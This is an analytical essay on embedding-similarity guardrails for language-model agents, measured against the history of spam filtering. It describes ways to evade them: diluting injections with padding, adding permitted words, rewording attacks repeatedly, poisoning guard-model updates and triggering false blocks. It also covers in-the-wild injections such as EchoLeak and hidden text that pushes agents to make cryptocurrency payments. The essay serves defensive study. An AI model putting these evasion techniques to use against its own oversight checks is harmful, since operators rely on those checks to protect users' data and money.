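The result is 0.32 for ten sentences whose embeddings are at right angles to one another (*D* = 1), and 0.85 for ten sentences on the same subject with *D* at 0.3. Dilution therefore depends on how varied a text is as well as how long it is. Gao and colleagues checked this by joining each of 600 groups of ten sentences from scientific papers into one text and running it through a real embedding model. The more the sentences differed, the further the whole text's embedding generally was from the embeddings of its sentences.

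Position also matters, which the simple average ignores. Lee and colleagues inserted meaningless placeholder text into documents and measured how similar the new embedding was to the original. If the insertion makes up a fifth of the text, the average predicts a similarity of 0.97. They compared three families of model, which differ in how they represent word order:

| How the model represents word order | Similarity after adding text at the start | After adding text at the end |
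|---|---|---|
| A fixed code for each position | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotation of the word vectors | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| A penalty for distance between words | 0.981 | 0.999 |

In the first two families, text at the end had about the predicted effect, and text at the start had a much larger one. In the third family, text in either position had little effect. Lee and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training, because developers usually shorten long training texts by cutting off the end. Position also mattered in the spam experiments, but mainly because some filters didn't process whole messages.

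Commercial embedding models vary too. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) compared the embeddings of short encyclopaedia passages with those of their beginnings, middles and ends. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the average similarities were 0.87, 0.75 and 0.73. For voyage-3-large, they were 0.87, 0.84 and 0.83, so its embeddings represented the whole passage more evenly. These scores are much higher than those in the dilution example because the parts of a passage share a topic.

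Length can also raise the scores of harmless texts. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut each of 20,000 comments from two political forums to several lengths. With the model BGE-base, the average similarity between two different comments rose from 0.45 at 10 words to 0.61 at 150. With another model, MPNet, it stayed between 0.12 and 0.16.

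A guardrail usually compares a message with a much shorter example, so the effect may be different there. But an operator who sets a threshold using short prompts should retest it on long emails, because dilution can lower the score of an email that contains an attack and, in some models, length alone may raise the score of a harmless one.

### Adding permitted words to pass an allow list

An allow list is open to a closer equivalent of the good-word attack, in which an attacker adds words typical of permitted text to an unwanted request. How much this helps the attacker depends partly on how far apart wanted and unwanted texts score. In API7's shop example, off-topic requests scored at most 0.180 and customer questions at least 0.309. The threshold of 0.3 separated them, but a question about order status passed by only 0.009.

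Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, tested added words on two filters for a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export controls. One was a centroid filter. It averaged the embeddings of 86 permitted questions and refused anything too far from that average. The other was a classifier trained on the same 86 questions and 86 unwanted ones. The researchers put one to five random export-control terms in front of each unwanted question. On the larger of their two test sets, with 336 questions, the filters refused these shares:

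| Embedding model | Centroid, one added term | Centroid, five added terms | Classifier, one added term | Classifier, five added terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 51% |
| bert-base-japanese | 71% | 58% | 96% | 64% |
| bge-m3 | 71% | 29% | 97% | 70% |
| sentence-bert-base | 78% | 20% | 89% | 57% |
| multilingual-e5-large | 55% | 9% | 98% | 68% |

Rzepka and colleagues concluded that the centroid filter withstood added words better than the trained classifier, but this held only for their strongest embedding model. The classifier did better with the other four. Their explanation is that permitted questions form a tight cluster, and that adding a jumble of terms, even on-topic ones, moves a text away from it. That would account for the first row of the table but not the rest.

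The filters may also refuse legitimate questions. The perfect score wouldn't show this, since a filter that refused everything would score 100%. The study used all 86 permitted questions to build the filters, which left none for testing how often they refused a legitimate one.

Good-word attacks still work against many embedding filters, and a few words can be enough. Lowd and Meek's spammers needed over a hundred words without feedback, but their filters classified whole emails, while these questions were short. Researchers also reported in 2025 that certain phrases shift the embeddings of many different texts, which is a concern for operators who share an embedding model.

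### Negation

Two texts can discuss the same thing and have opposite meanings. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) took a headline saying that polar bear DNA may help fight obesity and compared it with a paraphrase and with a version that added "not". Eight of nine embedding models gave the negated version a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both the same score.

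Cao then used a public collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. In about 23% of the pairs rated nearly equivalent, the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to its partner. This happened in about half of the pairs rated roughly similar.

In a guardrail, this mainly causes false positives. A company's advice never to follow instructions hidden in an email may score almost as high as the hidden instructions. Naive Bayes spam filters, which ignore word order, had a similar weakness.

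The embedding may still contain the information needed to tell a sentence from its negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined models that embed both images and text, and found that adding "not" moved the text embedding in a fairly consistent direction, but cosine similarity gave that change too little weight. Cao improved the handling of negation without retraining the embedding model, by giving more weight to the dimensions that reflected it. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead trained an embedding model further on examples written by a language model. Either method would change the similarity scores, so an operator who adopted one would have to set the thresholds again.

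### Harmless text about attacks

Like early spam filters, similarity guardrails can block harmless text that discusses the content they are meant to catch. In API7's test with text-embedding-3-small, more than half of the attacks scored no higher than one harmless request on a related topic.

Switching to a trained classifier doesn't necessarily help. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports tests on harmless prompts containing words common in injections. One classifier, Granite, wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Two others, ShieldGemma and the paper's own LLaDA-Guard, flagged none, so this type of false positive is avoidable.

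Li, Yu and colleagues studied language models trained to resist prompt injections in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026). Adding a single word associated with attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", raised wrongful refusals by up to 50%, while ordinary technical terms had no such effect. The models had also learned where injections usually appear. When a prompt contained two harmless exam questions, one trained version of Llama 3 refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time.

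## 2024 to 2026: Repeated attempts, list updates and abuse of the updates

API7's catch rates are for a single attempt at each attack. A real attacker can reword a blocked attack and send it again, and the operator can add newly discovered attacks to the blocklist.

### The chance that one rewording gets through

Suppose that a guardrail catches a share *c* of an attacker's rewordings, and that the fate of one has no bearing on the next. It catches all *n* of them with probability *c* multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one passes is

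$$1-c^n$$

In API7's test, the guardrail caught 53% of rewritten attacks with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 93% with Google's model. Here is what the formula gives for those two rates and for two better ones:

| Share of rewordings caught | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 47% | 96% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 93% | 7% | 30% | 52% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 63% |
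| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 10% |

Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless" because an attacker will look for the few that still work. His judgment is about right if attackers can try as often as they like, since 69 attempts give them an even chance of success, but it is too harsh if attempts cost money or alert the operator.

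The formula also assumes that rewordings succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely. If half of all attackers want something the guardrail always recognises and the other half face a catch rate of 86%, the average is still 93%, but only 39% of attackers get through within ten attempts, compared with 52% by the formula. But if attackers get better by learning from each refusal, the formula's figure is too low.

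A reworded text that gets past the guardrail must also work on the model. If the guardrail catches 93% of attempts and one in five of the texts that pass works, an attacker has a 13% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. The attackers bypassed most of the defences more than 90% of the time. They had plenty of computing power, and the study did not examine the resources a successful attack needed, so an operator can't tell from the results how many attempts to expect.

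### Rate limits and bans

An operator can limit how often each account sends requests, or ban accounts that keep triggering the guardrail. If a ban follows three blocked attempts, the average number of accounts an attacker needs is

$$\frac{1}{1-c^3}$$

This is about 5 accounts at a catch rate of 93% and 34 at 99%. At 10 cents each, the old black-market price of a Gmail account, 34 accounts cost $3.40. If each account needs a $20 subscription, they cost about $670. Bans can therefore matter a lot, but only if accounts are expensive. Nobody seems to have measured how bans and rate limits affect people attacking guardrails.

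Neither measure does much against indirect injection, because the victim's own account sends the attacker's text to the model, and banning that account would punish the victim.

Someone planting a prompt injection often can't see whether it worked, which makes it harder to adapt. But they can buy the same gateway or use the same embedding model and test their attacks privately. They would have to guess the operator's blocklist and threshold, so an injection that passed their tests might still fail against the victim.

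### Adding each new attack to the list

A similarity guardrail is easy to update, because the operator only has to add the text of an attack that got through. But somebody has to notice the attack first, and the update helps only if the next version of the attack resembles the one added.

Chang and colleagues tested a filter that automatically adds a prompt to its list of attacks when the prompt gets past the filter but the model's reply looks like the result of a jailbreak. They started with an empty list and switched off all outside sources of attacks. The filter's detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts, averaged over three runs on a mixture of attack methods. The filter learned templates quickly but did much worse on attacks that a language model kept rewriting.

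Detecting the misses was harder. Chang and colleagues also ran the filter, with its list of attacks already built up, on jailbreaks that they knew had worked on the target model. It missed 13.7% of them, and the check on the model's replies caught only 15.9% of those misses. At these rates, of every 137 jailbreaks that got past the filter, the program would detect and store about 22, and the other 115 would succeed without being stored. A list that grows this way adds mostly attacks that another filter can already detect.

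### Writing variants for the defence

A language model can reword attacks for the defender too. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, gave a defender as little as one successful example of each of six jailbreak methods. A language model then made 1,000 attempts to imitate the examples of each method, and the researchers used the results to update the defence in five ways:

- They trained a guard model (a language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe) on the imitations.
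- They trained a simple classifier on the imitations' embeddings.
- They showed a guard model the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt.
- They had a language model write text patterns that match the attacks.
- They had a language model write reminders to add to users' prompts.

Training the guard model worked best. After one example of each method, the trained guard cut the success rate of new attacks by 99.6% if they used the same methods and by 93.6% if they used altered versions of them. Without the imitations, 12% of attacks still succeeded against the trained guard, compared with about 1.3% with them.

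The embedding classifier gained less from the imitations, which roughly halved the success rate of attacks against it. It also lost more of its effect on altered versions than either approach that used a guard model. One of those approaches also used embeddings, but only to find relevant examples for the guard model. This suggests that embeddings are better at finding similar attacks than at making the final decision. The comparison is not quite fair to commercial products, though, because Peng and colleagues used a small embedding model, and a trained classifier instead of a list with a threshold.

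All five methods led to more refusals of harmless requests, although Peng and colleagues considered the increase acceptable.

To train its spam filter, Hotmail had to ask volunteers to label fresh mail every day, whereas a language model can turn one attack into hundreds of training examples. But the researchers had chosen the altered versions in advance, so nobody was trying to beat the updated guard. Lowd and Meek's retraining experiment had the same limitation.

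*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports similarly fast learning. Its guard model treats prompts unlike its training data as possible new attacks, and it needed a median of two updates to block every attack of a new kind. But *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later found that AdaptiveGuard never adapted to two new kinds of misinformation, because the prompts looked like ordinary text and didn't trigger an update.

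### How quickly commercial guardrails change

Ming and colleagues developed an update system with Sangfor, a Chinese security company that has used it for a commercial guardrail since April 2026. Once staff confirm a new threat, language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, and the program retrains the guardrail on a selection of them. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when people did the work by hand.

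The system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, because the models that wrote the examples were also weak in that language. Sangfor's staff then took over.

For two of the threats, Ming and colleagues give both kinds of error on test sets drawn mostly from real traffic:

| New threat | Attacks caught, original guardrail | After the update | Harmless texts blocked, original guardrail | After the update |
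|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| Jailbreaks using role-play | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

The original guardrail caught most role-play attacks by blocking nearly everything that involved role-play. Training on harmless examples corrected this. Adding blocklist entries can't fix such a problem, because a new entry can only block more.

The 16 to 24 hours don't include the time before anyone notices the threat. Sangfor's staff collect at least 30 examples of a new jailbreak technique before starting an update. To find new kinds of harmful content, the program computes embeddings of live traffic and looks for texts unusually far from all its training examples. It alerts staff once at least 30 such texts form a cluster. This is a sensible way to find a mass campaign, but an injection written for one company would never reach 30 copies.

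*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco updates its defenses. A program searches research papers and security news every night. For quick fixes, analysts review the most serious threats and write text patterns to block them, and Cisco tests each pattern on its stored prompts before releasing it. Updating a detection model takes longer, from several days to weeks, because the new version first runs alongside the old one without blocking anything while staff look for new false positives. Swanda and colleagues focus on releasing updates safely and don't measure how many more attacks the updates catch.

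An attacker can keep trying during these delays. At one attempt a minute, an attacker can make 960 attempts in 16 hours, and even a guardrail that catches 99.99% of attempts has a 9% chance of letting at least one through. At one attempt an hour, the attacker gets only 16 attempts, with a 15% chance of success against a guardrail that catches 99% and a 69% chance against one that catches 93%. Quick updates are therefore much more useful when something else slows the attacker down.

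Hotmail had an easier task than guardrail operators do, because spammers sometimes needed a week to adapt, while Hotmail could train a new filter in about an hour once it had the labels. A language model can now reword an attack in seconds, so the attacker can usually act faster than the operator.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid updates work best when each failure does little harm, and may be inadequate if one harmful output can do serious damage. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on," and Google continually updates its protection for Gemini in Workspace, its office software.

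### Who supplies the new examples

Operators who want to keep up with new attacks have to accept examples from strangers. Chang and colleagues' program searches for public collections of jailbreaks and judges each collection's quality partly by its popularity. Sangfor's staff take examples from customer reports, research papers and security forums. Attackers also supply examples directly whenever an operator learns from attacks on its own service.

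*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed how an attacker could abuse the updates in Peng and colleagues' method. According to the paper, Anthropic has adopted this method in its safeguards. The simulated attacker could submit only jailbreaks, and could not change harmless examples or labels. These jailbreaks made the model that writes the imitations produce misleading training examples. Eighteen jailbreaks were enough to corrupt about 1% of the 6,000 examples used to train a guard model.

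| The attacker's aim | Result with 1% of training examples corrupted |
|---|---|
| Block harmless multiple-choice questions | 100% blocked |
| Block harmless questions about professional law | 98% blocked |
| Block harmless requests that mention ChatGPT | At least 95% blocked |
| Get harmful requests past the guard by adding a chosen topic | Up to 96% missed |

The attacks in the first three rows resemble that of the contractor who poisons a client's spam filter to block a competitor's bid. They could be hard to notice because most other requests still work. When Huang and colleagues targeted single subjects, the guard blocked an average of 78% of harmless questions on those subjects and 5% on others. The effect on harmless requests in general is less clear because one part of the paper reports that up to 88% were blocked with 1% of the data corrupted, while another reports 39% to 50% with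 5% corrupted.

Screening the submissions with a language model only partly solved the problem. The model missed about 10% of the poisoned jailbreaks, so an attacker could compensate by submitting ten times as many, and it rejected 3.8% of the clean ones. When a model trained to resist prompt injection wrote the imitations, wrongful blocks fell from 98% to none in the one case tested. However, Huang and colleagues had not adapted their attack to that model, and they expect that a determined attacker could.

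A plain similarity blocklist is less exposed to poisoning, because a poisoned entry affects only texts close to it and can't make the guardrail miss an attack. It can still block legitimate text. Suppose an operator finds an injection in an invoice and puts the entire invoice on the list. If the injection makes up half of the text, the earlier dilution formula gives other invoices a similarity of about 0.71 to this entry, well above a threshold of 0.47, so the guardrail would block them. The operator can avoid this by listing only the injected passage. On an allow list, a bad entry can let unwanted text through.

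Ming and colleagues still require a person to confirm each new threat, partly to keep the system "hard to poison", but they don't report testing whether this prevents poisoning. Huang and colleagues got their results in a laboratory, and there is little evidence that anyone has poisoned the list of a working guardrail. Spammers have cast false "not spam" votes, which is a reason to expect attempts if money is at stake.

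### Making a guardrail block or stall legitimate work

An attacker can also make a guardrail block legitimate users without changing its training or its list. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) made one guard model reject over 97% of harmless requests by inserting a short, innocuous-looking text into them. To get this result, the attacker had to know the guard model's inner workings and be able to alter the victim's requests.

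Attackers can also slow down guardrails that reason at length before deciding. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) slowed such guardrails by up to 148 times by planting text in material that agents read. A time limit doesn't fully solve this, because when a check runs out of time, the operator must either allow the action, which could let an attack through, or block it, which stops legitimate work.

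Similarity guardrails are much harder to stall because they don't reason about a text before deciding, but they are easy to trigger. AISIX refuses a whole request if any message it checks matches the blocklist. If the operator has configured it to screen fetched content, a stranger could interrupt an agent's work on an inbox by emailing it an old, well-known attack. The agent would be safe from the attack but unable to finish its task. Zhang's and Zhou's groups measured these effects in experiments, so it is unclear how often real attackers try anything similar.

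### Injections found on web pages and in mail

Real attacks on agents are still mostly crude. Google published a survey in April 2026 based on an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google searched for known injection patterns, then used a language model and human reviewers to remove false positives. The remaining matches were pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search engine promotion, helpful guidance for AI models and some malicious attacks, according to SecurityWeek.

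A few injections asked the agent to send out private files. But Google saw few of the advanced attacks that researchers published in 2025 and concluded that attackers were not yet using that research at scale, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

The survey probably missed some attacks, because it searched for known patterns and left out social media. Google also reports an "overwhelming number" of false positives in its first experiments, many of them from research papers and articles about prompt injection. A similarity guardrail that screens web pages for an agent would have trouble with the same pages.

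Detections of malicious content rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to a daily.dev summary of Google's findings. At that pace, they would triple in a year.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) confirmed injections on thousands of web pages. Most followed a fairly small number of templates, but there were also many rare variants. This favors similarity guardrails for now, because Alanova and colleagues' long blocklist caught over 90% of templated injections in English. The rare variants are likely to be harder to catch.

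Prompt injections are rare in some parts of the web. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) reports a scan of the headers (technical information sent along with a web page) of 217 million web responses. Almost 8,000 sites had headers with text for AI agents, but the scan found only 30 injection attempts. Signals Corps, the company that ran the scan, later checked files that 113,457 websites provide for AI models and found two attempts. The company sells protection for agents, so it had no reason to play down the threat.

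Other reports describe attackers who want money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way. The nearly 10,000 email injections that Microsoft's filters caught in four weeks come to about 360 a day, far fewer than the billions of spam messages that Gmail blocks daily.

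These are counts of injections that somebody found. They don't reveal how many agents followed the instructions, or how many injections nobody noticed.

### What an attempt costs

Chang and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of what it costs to reword an attack. Their filter's first stage spends about 0.6 cents per prompt on a language model that reads 8,500 tokens and writes 1,600. Rewording a short attack might take a tenth as much text, or about 0.06 cents. If rewordings pass independently, an attacker needs 1/(1 − *c*) of them on average to get one past the guardrail:

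| Share of rewordings caught | Average number needed | Cost of writing them |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 2 | 0.1 cents |
| 93% | 14 | 0.9 cents |
| 99% | 100 | 6 cents |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 60 cents |

At this price, a million individually written messages would cost $600. Storm's pharmacy spam earned less than $4 per million messages under the earlier assumptions, so its operators could not have afforded to write each one individually. An attacker who needs only one success could afford to, even if the guardrail caught 99.9% of rewordings and only one in five of the rest worked on the agent. Writing enough messages for one success would then cost $3 on average, which a single diverted payment could easily cover.

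Besides writing the variants, an attacker has to test them and get one in front of an agent that can reach something valuable. Those steps probably cost much more than the writing, though reliable figures are scarce.

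## 2025 to 2026: Which spam defences carry over to agents

Spammers could fool every text filter that email providers built. Providers contained spam by also judging senders, limiting accounts and updating their filters quickly, which left spammers with too little income to keep up. Attacks on agents differ from spam in ways that weaken some of these defences more than others.

### How agents differ from inboxes

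Spam that gets past a filter wastes a moment of its reader's time, and it usually does nothing if nobody opens it. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Labs researchers disclosed in mid-2025, worked without the victim opening the email. According to Sysdig, a security company, Copilot read the message during background processing, and a later, unrelated question triggered the data leak.

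Spammers also had to send many messages, which gave filters plenty of copies to learn from. Someone attacking an agent that can make payments may need to succeed only once, and the operator may never see a second copy of the attack.

A receiving mail server can check which domain a message came from, but the text an agent reads often has several authors. A shop's web page may contain the shop's description, customers' reviews and another company's advertisement, all at one address.

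An agent's operator has an advantage over a mail provider, which can't control what people do after reading a message. The operator chooses the agent's tools, the data it can reach and the actions that need a person's approval.

### Does a defence need a well-defined problem?

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, a 2025 position paper for an IEEE workshop, Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that security problems were much better defined for spam filters. An attack worked if the filter accepted a spam message, and researchers could measure this on a test set. Language models produce free text for many purposes, so people disagree about which outputs are harmful. Attackers can try almost any input, and companies change their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. Researchers haven't solved even the simpler problems after a decade,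 so Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work on the harder ones may achieve little.

The history of spam gives some reason for optimism, because providers kept inboxes usable even though spammers could still fool their text classifiers. Spam was also hard to define precisely, since one subscriber may want a newsletter that another considers junk. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear. If an agent sends an email its user didn't authorise, the attack has succeeded.

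However, they think researchers have made little progress on preventing the worst failures, as opposed to typical ones. Spam filters mostly needed to prevent typical failures. An inbox is still good if one message in a thousand is bad, but an agent that obeys one injection in a thousand could empty a bank account. The spam precedent is therefore encouraging for agents whose mistakes are minor, but much less so for agents whose mistakes are serious.

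### Knowing where text came from

Sender authentication let mail providers keep a reliable record of each domain's behaviour. For agents, the closest counterpart is a signature on the tools and add-ons they use. Each tool has a description that the model reads, and an attacker can hide instructions in it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes a scheme called ETDI that adds signatures and version numbers to tool definitions so operators can detect tampering. Anthropic also maintains a directory of tools whose descriptions and functions have passed a review. A signed tool can still be malicious, just as a spammer's own domain can pass authentication, but signatures make forgery harder and help operators keep a record of each signer's behaviour.

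Agents can have identities too. Kim and colleagues describe systems that identify the user, the individual agent or even a single task, with access that expires when the task ends. None of the six open-source agents they examined had identity management.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Nandy, 2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six cooperating agents. Signing the agents' messages and tracking where their contents came from reduced injections from one agent to another by 91%.

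Tracking the contents is essential because an honest agent can pass on a stranger's text under its own name. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three agents. One fetched job applicants' details from a database. A coordinating agent summarised them and told the third to send the summary to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database ended up in the message to the third agent, which treated it as part of its user's request and also emailed the details to an outsider. The phishing message that carried Atlassian's valid signature exploited a similar weakness.

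Text from the open web usually lacks such a record. An operator can block known malicious sites, but a shop's good reputation is little evidence about a review posted there yesterday. An agent that reads email is better protected, because the mail provider has already checked the sender.

Reputation systems can also exclude honest people. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, note that inboxes improved while small senders faced barriers they often couldn't understand or challenge. Large companies set many of the standards in a forum closed to most senders. Gamba and colleagues see a similar pattern in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, because platform companies sit on its governing board and users' organisations have no formal role.

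Source identity carries over in part. It works for tools and for messages between agents, but poorly for pages with many authors.

### Allow lists for agents with one job

An allow list suits an agent with a narrow task, because its operator can describe the wanted requests more easily than every possible attack. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe a filter that Uber uses for customer-facing agents. They considered four designs:

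- **Embedding lookup** compares a message with stored examples of allowed and forbidden requests.
- **A language model** reads written descriptions of both kinds of request and answers "allow" or "block".
- **A hybrid** uses embeddings for messages very similar to a stored example and sends the rest to a language model.
- **A fine-tuned classifier** learns from examples for each agent.

Embedding lookup was the fastest, but Uber's team gave it the lowest rating for accuracy. Each agent needed its own examples and a carefully chosen threshold, and the method worked poorly on new kinds of request. The fine-tuned classifier got worse when Uber added agents or changed what they could do. The team rated the language model and the hybrid equally accurate and chose the language model because it was simpler to run. The paper gives only ratings such as "low" and "high" for this comparison, so the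 size of the difference is unknown.

Pal and colleagues then tested different lists with the language model, using 2,000 messages to and from four kinds of agent, such as a banking assistant:

| What the language model received | Attacks blocked | Out-of-scope messages blocked | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| An allow list | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
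| The allow list after revision | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| A blocklist | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| The revised allow list and a blocklist | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The blocklist missed most out-of-scope messages because they weren't attacks. A request to book a hotel is harmless, for example, but a banking assistant shouldn't handle it. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) notes that an earlier injection detector was tested for wrongful blocking on general harmless prompts, without regard to any particular agent's scope.

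Pal and colleagues concluded that a blocklist was not a useful addition to the allow list. Adding it reduced missed attacks from 15 to 4 out of 500, but blocked another 46 of every 1,000 legitimate messages. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attack would do. It would not be worthwhile for a chatbot that answers questions about refunds, but it might be for an agent that moves money.

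The revised list's results may be somewhat inflated because the team improved it by studying its mistakes, although they also checked it on held-out messages. In a separate comparison, the model Uber chose approved 15% of a set of general attacks. A smaller model approved only 7%, but it blocked 7% to 15% of legitimate requests.

Allow lists carry over to narrow agents, but the evidence has one major gap. Pal and colleagues tested attacks by an agent's own users, and their filter doesn't check the web pages and tool results that the agent reads.

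### Where similarity lists remain useful

Speed used to be a strong argument for embeddings. With the language model in Chang and colleagues' jailbreak filter, each check took 6.8 seconds on average. Uber's model took a median of 95 milliseconds in the first comparison and 19 to 25 milliseconds in later tests on improved servers. Outside services were too slow, so Uber had to run the model on its own hardware. A smaller company may therefore still save time and money by using embeddings first.

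The risk in a hybrid lies in approving messages quickly. Suppose that 90% of a message is an exact copy of a permitted request and the remaining 10% is an unrelated harmful instruction. By the earlier dilution formula, its similarity to the permitted request is

$$\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{0.9^2+0.1^2}}\approx0.99$$

A hybrid that approves anything above 0.95 would let this message through without showing it to the language model. It is safer to use embeddings only to block close copies of known attacks, and to let the language model judge everything else.

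Similarity blocklists partly carry over to agents, as a way to stop repeated attacks. A new entry can take effect immediately, while retraining a guardrail may take a day, and a guard model can use the list to look up similar attacks. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) compares guardrails in general to web application firewalls, which can catch known attacks but don't make an insecure program secure.

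### Rate limits and account costs

The limits that made bulk spam unprofitable can also slow down a user who keeps rewording a jailbreak, but not someone who plants text for an agent to read. One email is within any sending limit, and posting a review may be free.

An operator can limit the agent's actions instead. For example, a hypothetical attacker might spend $200 on testing and planting injections for each success. Diverting one $5,000 payment would easily cover this. But if the agent needs approval to send more than $100 to a new recipient, the attack loses money, even though the attacker sends no more text than before.

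Rate limits on senders therefore carry over only to direct attacks. Against planted text, the useful limit is on what the agent can do.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

Some attacks can't be recognised from their text. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a collection of 4,200 email scenarios in which pairs of businesslike emails differed by one clause. In one version, the sender claimed an authority the user had not granted. Two injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a measure of how often a detector ranks a bad email above a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Telling the emails apart required knowing what the user had allowed the agent to do, and the detectors didn't have that information.

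A program called Task Shield compares each instruction and tool call with the user's goal. According to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), Task Shield reduced the attack success rate to 2.07% on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, while the agent completed 69.79% of its ordinary tasks.

Nandy combined four defences: signing messages, cleaning text that passes between agents, restricting tools, and searching for unusual communication. Together they reduced the overall success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2%. If attempts succeeded independently at the lower rate, an attacker would still have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 17 attempts.

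*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that layers help most when they fail for different reasons, and recommends checks at different points between the incoming text and the action. If three checks each miss 10% of attacks independently, 0.1% get past all three, but up to 10% do if the checks all read the same text and the same wording misleads them. Layers can also interfere with each other. Kim and colleagues give the example of a cleaning program that removes safety instructions a later guardrail relies on.

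Layered scoring carries over to agents as long as some of the evidence comes from outside the text, such as the text's source, the user's request or the proposed action.

### Screening parts of a text separately

Dividing a long web page into passages counters padding, as it did with spam, but it also gives the filter more chances to make a false match. To block no more than 1% of harmless 20-passage pages, the filter can falsely match only about 0.05% of passages, if false matches are independent. This requires a higher similarity threshold, which lets more reworded attacks through.

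Language models may cope better with mixed text. Pal and colleagues added out-of-scope or harmful requests to legitimate ones, and their filter blocked 92.2% of the 180 combined messages without splitting them into parts. But half of these messages had 37 words or fewer, and the longest had 152, so the result is weak evidence about long documents.

*Twin Agent* (2026) reports that successful attacks on the strongest recent models seem to need fairly long injections. If so, an injection may fill a whole passage, which would make it easier to detect. An attacker could still spread an instruction over several passages, so this defence carries over only in part.

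### Separating instructions from data

Databases became much safer when programmers separated commands from data. Researchers have tried to train language models to make a similar distinction by giving a developer's instructions priority over other text. In the tests that Red Hat describes, this training stopped between 72% and about 95% of attacks, so even in the best result about one attack in 20 succeeded.

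CaMeL, another design, enforces the separation outside the model. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague:

1. A planning model sees the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the notes.
2. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, gets a summary and sends it to the colleague.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
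4. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and can check security rules before using a tool.

An instruction hidden in the notes can distort the summary, but it can't add a step that sends the notes to a stranger, because the planning model has already written the program. The instruction can still influence which of the program's existing branches runs. The system needs additional security rules to stop an approved step from sending data to the wrong person.

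Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL, with the additional security rules switched off, on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents work together. They ran 949 attacks on each model. Their extension, Multi-CaMeL, also keeps instructions and untrusted data separate when one agent calls another.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
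| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL did so because one agent passed untrusted text to another as an instruction.

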